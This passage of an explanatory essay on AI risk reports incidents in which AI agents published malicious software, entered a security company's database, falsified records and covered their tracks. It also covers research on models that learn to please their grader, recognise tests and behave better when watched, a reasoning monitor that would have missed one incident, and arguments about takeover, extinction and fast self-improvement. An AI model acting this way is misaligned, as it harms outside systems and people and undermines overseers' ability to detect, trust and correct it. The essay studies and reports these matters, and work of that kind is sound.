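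Anthropic found something similar when it investigated four incidents in its own tests. It had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

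Anthropic first said these incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

### Learning to please the grader

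The incidents show what models did, but not what the models had learned to aim at, which is much harder to find out. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model trained this way could end up trying to do what its developers want, or trying to satisfy the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model would behave the same way.

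In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to distinguish a model that cares about its grader from one that cares about its developer's wishes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy would break the promise more often if the model cared about the grader, and the second would do so more often if it cared about the leadership's wishes.

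They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it predicted that honesty would score well, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

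They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party. Training another model to cheat on tests increased its sensitivity to the grader, measured by the shift in its behaviour, from 33 points to 86.

This is good evidence for the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, and better than any analogy with evolution. It is limited, though, because the o3 versions had received no safety training, so they were not the product that people used, and the experiments covered only coding tasks. Seeking a good grade is also different from seeking power. The worry is about what such a model would do when no grader is monitoring it, when the grader is easy to fool, or when it could take control of the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly preoccupied with their scorer, although nobody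 has shown that the same kind of training caused this.

### Are newer models better?

Newer models behave better on several measures. Järviniemi and colleagues report a test in which AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with opportunities to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1 percent or less. Anthropic's own recreation of its incidents shows a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two of the newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Those two models were at or below 1 percent in AISI's test, so the rate depends heavily on the scenario.

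Anthropic also has a tentative explanation for the improvement. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and that its released models have generally shown less of it over time. If that holds up, a fairly ordinary change to training could remedy at least one of the faults behind the incidents.

Similarly, AISI had previously looked for signs that three earlier Claude models would sabotage safety research and found none, though it warns that a sophisticated model might try only when confident of success.

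In AISI's test, newer OpenAI models tried to deliver malicious code more often. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32 percent. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring because the main reason it wrote for holding back was that the attack would be impractical. When the newer Claude models and the two newer OpenAI models held back, they mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

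### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The model may have behaved well because it noticed the test, just as a restaurant may clean up for an announced inspection.

Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's simulated challenges. The later Claude models attacked far less and mentioned a possible test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

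Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes its surroundings are fake may attack a fake person even if it would not attack a real one. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent hard to interpret. But this defence is much weaker now that Mythos 5 has written much the same thing while pressuring a real maintainer. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, models doing actual work wrote that they were in a simulation.

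A model that has learned to please its grader makes the problem worse, because it has a reason to behave well in exactly the situations that researchers can observe. Højmark and colleagues saw a small example of this when one model had to choose between the user's preference and the grader's. It chose the user's, on the grounds that graders would reward that.

Researchers have some ways around this. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what their models believed, so that the test itself contained no obvious clue. AISI and Anthropic replayed records of real incidents. Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning, which was essential to every investigation described here, but this can also fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's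 claims about a simulation. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

### Early signs or ordinary faults?

One can read these incidents as an early form of the behaviour that MIRI and Bostrom warned about. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but deception, unauthorised access and false records turned out to be useful for their narrow tasks. AISI wrote that goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers.

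These incidents may instead be serious but repairable engineering faults. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards, the agents could reach the internet, and several of the tasks were impossible or badly specified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems the company had already described in earlier models. Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. It concludes that the consequences were worse than before but the type of misalignment was not new.

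The second reading better describes present systems. Every agent described here was trying to finish a task or pass a test that people had given it. The Hugging Face attack largely faded when the runs of the agents coordinating it ended. None of the investigations found a model with a lasting aim of its own, and without one the argument doesn't lead to people losing control for good. However, Anthropic's finding on oversight doesn't extend to the other two incidents, in which agents falsified records or covered their tracks. In AISI's test, one agent also left public offers of collaboration that later agents found and used.

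But ordinary engineering may not be enough. An engineer repairs a fault by noticing it, fixing it and checking that it has gone. Anthropic did not find misalignment this severe in its testing before release, and when it searched for the origin of the biased reasoning, it found no definite root cause. Evaluation awareness makes it harder to check that a fix has worked. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, it will become harder to tell a repaired model from one that has only learned to behave well when tested. MIRI described this situation before there was much evidence for it.

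The faults found in AI systems in 2026 were at least visible, and the systems were weak enough that people could stop them. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier that would reliably hold back a more capable agent.

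## Would losing control of AI mean that everyone dies?

If a future AI system permanently escaped human control, many people might still survive. Humans took over most of the planet's land and drove some other species extinct, but not all of them. Predicting human extinction requires a separate and demanding argument, because people live almost everywhere and some of them hardly depend on power grids or global trade. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction if anyone survived. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to the survivors.

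Researchers have suggested several ways that losing control of AI could kill everyone. AI could kill people because they are a threat to it, or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. A war could break out while AI was gaining power. Or AI could slowly replace people in the economy and government until nobody had a reason to provide for them.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

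RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were all sceptical, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

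A RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer, one of the researchers, thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so to cause extinction AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team judged deliberate heating of the planet to be a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

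In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, without detection
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it

The team concluded that extinction was not plausible unless some actor deliberately sought it, and that even then the actor would face major obstacles. But Vermeer acknowledges that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

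This is reassuring about an AI that attacks while people still run the world, but much less so about one that has already taken over. An AI that ran the factories and power stations would already control the physical systems it needed, might well have machines to maintain it, and would have little need to hide. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaigning nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, similarly argues that killing a population is far easier for whoever already rules it, and that an AI in lasting control could take as long as it liked. Of RAND's four requirements, the first, a motive, is the one most in doubt after a takeover.

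### Would it bother to spare anyone?

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people could still kill them for resources, one of two motives he gives. Living things contain usable energy. The sun provides far more, but an AI that enclosed it to collect its power would leave the Earth to freeze. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's version, in which the builders of a hydroelectric scheme flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

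The other motive is security, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever.

If Soares is right about resources, an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. RAND's team thought that nobody could heat the planet to a lethal degree by accident, partly because it would require hiding the work from human observers, but an AI that had already taken over might not need to hide it.

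The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 percent, and that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A very powerful AI could also protect itself from human interference using almost none of its resources.

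If keeping people alive took so small a share of an AI's resources, even a slight preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano says people would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He also accepts that a slight dislike of people would be just as decisive.

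Soares answered that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans. But he expected it to make improved copies instead of keeping the original humans, much as people who preserve a landscape tend to adjust it to their taste.

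Christiano is right that keeping humans alive would take very little of an AI's resources, so its indifference would have to be nearly total to result in everyone's death. Soares shows in his reply that a vague fondness for humans wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the AI would have to care about the people who actually exist. Neither of them can say with much confidence what a future system would care about, so their exchange doesn't support near-certainty that humans would die out after a takeover, or that they would survive.

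Christiano thought the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems. A few days' delay would barely matter to a whole civilisation, but it could make one side lose a war, so each side might strip the planet of resources to avoid falling behind. He also worried that weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover because they had no gentler way to ensure they won. If so, an AI only just strong enough to take over could be deadlier than one with an overwhelming advantage. Soares expected less conflict between AI systems because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily.

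Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion, gave extremely rough odds. If a misaligned AI took over, he saw a 50 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply about a one in three chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50 percent to perhaps 20, which would reduce the chance of extinction to about 13 percent if the two-thirds estimate still held. These odds assume a takeover, so the overall chance of extinction by this route would be lower.

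### Would people be worth keeping?

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that an AI with no concern for people might keep them alive for what they produce. He compares such an AI to a dictator, who can take more in the long run by taxing his subjects than by ruining them.

In Thompson's model, an AI that takes everything gets S in the first period and a smaller amount, s, in each later one, because people with nothing to gain stop producing. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every period. It prefers to tax when

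δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it places on output one period later compared with output now. Suppose that taking everything brings 100 units this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing brings 40 every year. The AI then taxes if it values next year's output at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient. In his account, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't move to the territory of a rival AI, and that the AI is short-sighted.

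The weak point in Thompson's argument is the figure of 10, which assumes that the AI has little to gain from replacing people. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. The AI would benefit from designing spacecraft and letting humans do the mining. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that workers produce enough to justify the land and energy that keep them alive. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining ones exist because people like them. If robots on the same land could produce 50 units a year, the AI would get 100 at once and 50 a year afterwards by taking everything, compared with 40 a year from taxes. The more patient the AI was, the more it would gain by getting rid of people.

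### War on the way

People might also die before any AI was in charge. Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race to superintelligence could lead the United States and China to war, since either might risk a nuclear conflict to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. They see a similar danger between people and AI. If people feared that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and it expected them to shut it down, each side might have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

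RAND judged that a nuclear war would leave survivors. It warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and a ruined society would also struggle to resist a hostile AI. Nuclear war therefore makes extinction more likely, but it is far more likely to kill billions of people than to kill everyone.

### Slow displacement

All of this assumes some kind of seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without one, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

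Their argument starts from the observation that societies serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending about 70 percent. People earn money by working, and companies supply what they want to buy. If AI did the work, workers would earn much less, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. Companies that insisted on human supervision would lose out to faster competitors.

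Governments, too, depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the police, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes on AI profits. They make a similar point about culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without any human followers.

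Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the infrastructure they depend on. The group thinks this could plausibly end in "human extinction or similar outcomes".

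Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this and tried to stop it, each remedy would create another dependence. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer relies on them. With an automated police force, the state would also have little to fear from protests.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this scenario too mechanical because its feedback only ever makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks resistance could slow or reverse the process, but he also expects that the mere prospect of superintelligence could cause serious social conflict.

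Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose influence this way, but a much weaker case that they would die out. In a hugely productive economy, a small tax could feed everyone, just as Christiano's AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. But those in power would have to keep choosing to pay that tax, because everyone else could no longer make them.

### Alive but powerless

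If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, most researchers would still call it an existential catastrophe. This outcome can fit Bostrom's definition. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) count an AI takeover as a catastrophe whether people go extinct or only lose control of their future. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the loss permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining their influence.

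A world like this could take very different forms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise three forms described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. People could live comfortably under disenfranchisement. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

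Surviving without control of the world may be nearly as bad as extinction for anyone who cares mainly about the very long term, though people disagree about whether AI successors would make the loss less serious. But it is still far better for most people to live in a world they don't run than to die along with their children.

### Claims that merge the two

Public warnings often blur this difference. The clearest case is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss in the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* Two years earlier, Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that he was not confidently arguing against humanity getting a small future somewhere, perhaps on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He said he hadn't thought much about whether extinction or such a future was likelier, because the difference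 mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in that discussion, objected that most people care much more about whether they will be killed than about who controls the universe. He argued that predicting near-certain death misleads them if the prediction is false, just as climate activists would mislead people by saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anybody, saying that nearly every future he found plausible involved something he would squarely call death. That is a fair defence of his sincerity, but the title is still far more certain than the arguments for it justify.

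Other claims combine the two outcomes less obviously. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, describes a chain of reasoning that 12 pessimistic speakers used to get from misaligned superintelligence to "extinction or catastrophic harm". The 25 percent median in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders also covers both outcomes, so it is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

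Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of treating evidence that extinction would be difficult as evidence that losing control would be tolerable. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain extinction. But his team deliberately excluded the collapse of society and didn't study permanent disempowerment, so its findings can't show that the benefits are worth those risks.

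## How fast could AI advance once it does AI research?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better machine than any person could, and its successor could design an even better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which are then better at doing that research.

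If this process takes decades, developers will have many chances to learn from failures that people can still see and stop, but they may get hardly any if it takes a few months. *Why They Disagree* compares the views of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about what today's technology can do but disagree about how soon more capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

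### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might grow within weeks, or even hours, from a minor project in one laboratory into something more powerful than the rest of the world. He pointed to human evolution, in which a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's made civilisation possible. According to Der Spiegel (2026), AI researchers were already calling this kind of leap "foom" in 2008.

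Hanson replied that progress nearly always comes from many small discoveries, which people make in different places and share through trade and copying. He said no invention had ever let one workshop outgrow the world economy, and he didn't see why self-improving software would be the first. He could imagine the economy growing enormously faster, but expected the growth to be spread across many competing firms.

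So far, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has been quite right. AI has improved through many incremental advances at several companies whose capabilities stay fairly close, much as Hanson expected. But a few laboratories build general-purpose models that get better at many things at once, which looks more like what Yudkowsky described. Later researchers have tried to frame the dispute in terms they can quantify.

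### When a feedback loop speeds up

AI that helps build better AI won't necessarily cause an explosion in AI progress, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an analysis for the research group Forethought, compares these two effects using a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

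Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. The laboratory has accumulated 100 units of research effort and adds 10 a month, so it needs ten months to double the total. For simplicity, suppose the software improves only at the end of each doubling. The better software then lets the same chips do more research each month, but the next doubling requires 200 units.

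| Doubling of total effort | Units needed | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 200 | 5 | 14 |
| Third | 400 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Fourth | 800 | 1.25 | 28 |

If r is 2, software becomes four times as efficient after each doubling of effort. The laboratory adds 40 units a month in the second period and 160 in the third, so each period is shorter than the last even though it requires more work. If r is 0.5, software improves by only 41 percent each time, which is too little to keep up with the growing amount of work, so each period is longer. If r is 1, every period lasts ten months, and progress is exponential with a constant growth rate.

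Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of r of about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. After adjusting for limited computing power and other factors, they prefer an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, the second doubling in the example would take 8.7 months and the third 7.6, so progress would accelerate fairly gently.

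They put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. They think the chance would rise to about 75 percent if AI also designed better chips, and to about 90 percent if robots built the chip factories too. These figures leave out regulation and any deliberate slowdown. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits.

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The chance of one from software improvements alone now looks roughly even. Estimates range from a process that fizzles out to one much faster than anything in the history of computing.

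### The AI Futures Project's 18 months

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones:

- An automated coder is AI that fully automates software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

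In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that the last of these could automate nearly all white-collar work. The project estimates that going from the first milestone to the last would take 1.5 years at full speed.

The 18-month estimate is a judgment, because nobody has observed any of this progress. The economist Li Gan built a scenario around it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, and the AI at the end would do research ten times as fast as the AI at the start if both ran on the same chips. Under these assumptions, the laboratory would make only about half the progress in the first 15 months and the rest in the last three.

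If anything like this is right, the early part of a takeoff would be a poor guide to the later part. People who saw a year of manageable progress would be wrong to assume they had another year to react.

### Has it started?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects in *An Alien Mind* that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI thinks AI can yet build its own successor without people, but Amodei said in a later essay, quoted by Lifland, that it might be able to in the near future.

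The companies have also published figures on their own research:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour in its research organisation for every workday by a person.

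These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

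This estimate warrants caution. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of about 2. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

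Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, around the time that companies began building models that reason step by step. METR's baseline period covers the months after that, so the newer speed-up is mostly in addition to the older one. But the older speed-up shows that a faster year doesn't by itself prove there is a feedback loop.

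Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says that simply extrapolating from it implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) depends on the acceleration compounding, which is the point in dispute.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Much of the dispute is about research taste, the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Taste matters more as coding gets easier, because a laboratory with unlimited programmers still has to decide how to use its chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability.

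Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research problems and gave each model up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the programming. Twenty-four human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked on the same problems with the same AI programmer. If a model needed 20 hours of chip time to match a score that the best expert reached in 40, they gave it a multiplier of 2.

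The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. For the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the change in trend is hard to dismiss.

The final results did not improve any faster. Their quality, measured against the experts' scores, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, even as models needed much less computing to reach good answers.

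Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the limit of 40 hours of computing than to a limit of AI.

A more serious limitation is that the tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and somebody else had chosen the problems. Real AI research often has no clear scoring method. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation.

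Still, this part of research taste could change forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using the settings of the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance of it arriving before 2030 from 46 to 69 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that AI's ability to choose problems improves as fast as its ability to choose experiments.

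### Is the loop strong enough?

The condition on r assumes that AI already does all the research. Today people and AI share the work, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research, which is essentially r, by two other quantities: how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI's abilities respond to more efficient software. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

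Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI research to accelerate by itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by around 9 percent. On that estimate, AI was speeding up research, but the feedback loop had only about 60 percent of the strength it needed. The researchers think the loop has been getting stronger.

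TasteVal could close the gap, because the economists' calculation left out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that including it makes the loop self-sustaining under most of the economists' assumptions, provided AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the result holds only under the more optimistic assumptions, and it fails under all of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. So an explosion might start only once AI automates all of the research.

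### Harder ideas and scarce chips

Thorstad doubts that such a loop could last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, so a field may need more and more researchers just to keep up its pace. In the standard example, economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

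But this example shows why progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r was roughly 5. Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure for recent chip technology. Chips didn't cause an explosion because people were doing the research, and the number of researchers grew fairly slowly.

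Thorstad's better point is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in abilities such as playing chess. Forethought tries to allow for this by counting a software improvement as a doubling when it helps research as much as doubling the software's running efficiency would, but nobody can measure that directly. Thorstad is right that the claim of an explosion needs much more evidence than Good offered, but his argument doesn't show that r is below 1.

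Computing power may be a tighter limit than ideas. Pachocki sees most new algorithms as discoveries that companies made while moving to larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments are that important, a million extra automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run them.

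Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that experiments are expensive and that training a new system takes months, but reply that better algorithms make both cheaper and faster, so these obstacles shrink as research advances. After allowing for computing limits, they put r between 0.5 and 2, which still includes both outcomes. A laboratory that chooses its experiments better also gets more out of each chip, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal.

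The loop could also run quickly for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these short periods of fast progress "growth spurts", and think they are likely because AI will be better at some parts of research than others.

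No limit on the speed of AI-driven research was visible by late 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that time is running out. But a bottleneck that appears only when AI takes over the last human tasks wouldn't show up while people are still doing them.

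### Fast in the laboratory, slow in the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid invention changes the world slowly. Companies must first turn a new method into products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. Electric power took about forty years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

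Cunningham and colleagues reach a related conclusion by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient while improving much less at tasks where success is hard to measure. Pachocki says that current methods do improve easily measured abilities faster. A kind of intelligence explosion might therefore occur inside a laboratory while hospitals and building sites changed little.

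This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that jump straight from better AI to a transformed economy. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI system can be dangerous without having customers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that ability alone doesn't give a system power, and that people decide what access it gets. But OpenAI tried and failed to restrict the access of the test agents that attacked Hugging Face.

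Slow adoption also delays defences. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of a project to look for them. The hard part then became fixing them quickly enough. An AI exploiting such flaws wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it, and each system would remain vulnerable until the people protecting it installed the repair.

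## Why would slower development be safer?

How much a delay improves safety depends on how people use the extra time. The most obvious use is alignment research, such as finding the cause of the biased reasoning in Anthropic's models. Work like this takes months, and if AI capabilities grew very quickly, a much stronger system might replace the one researchers were studying before they finished.

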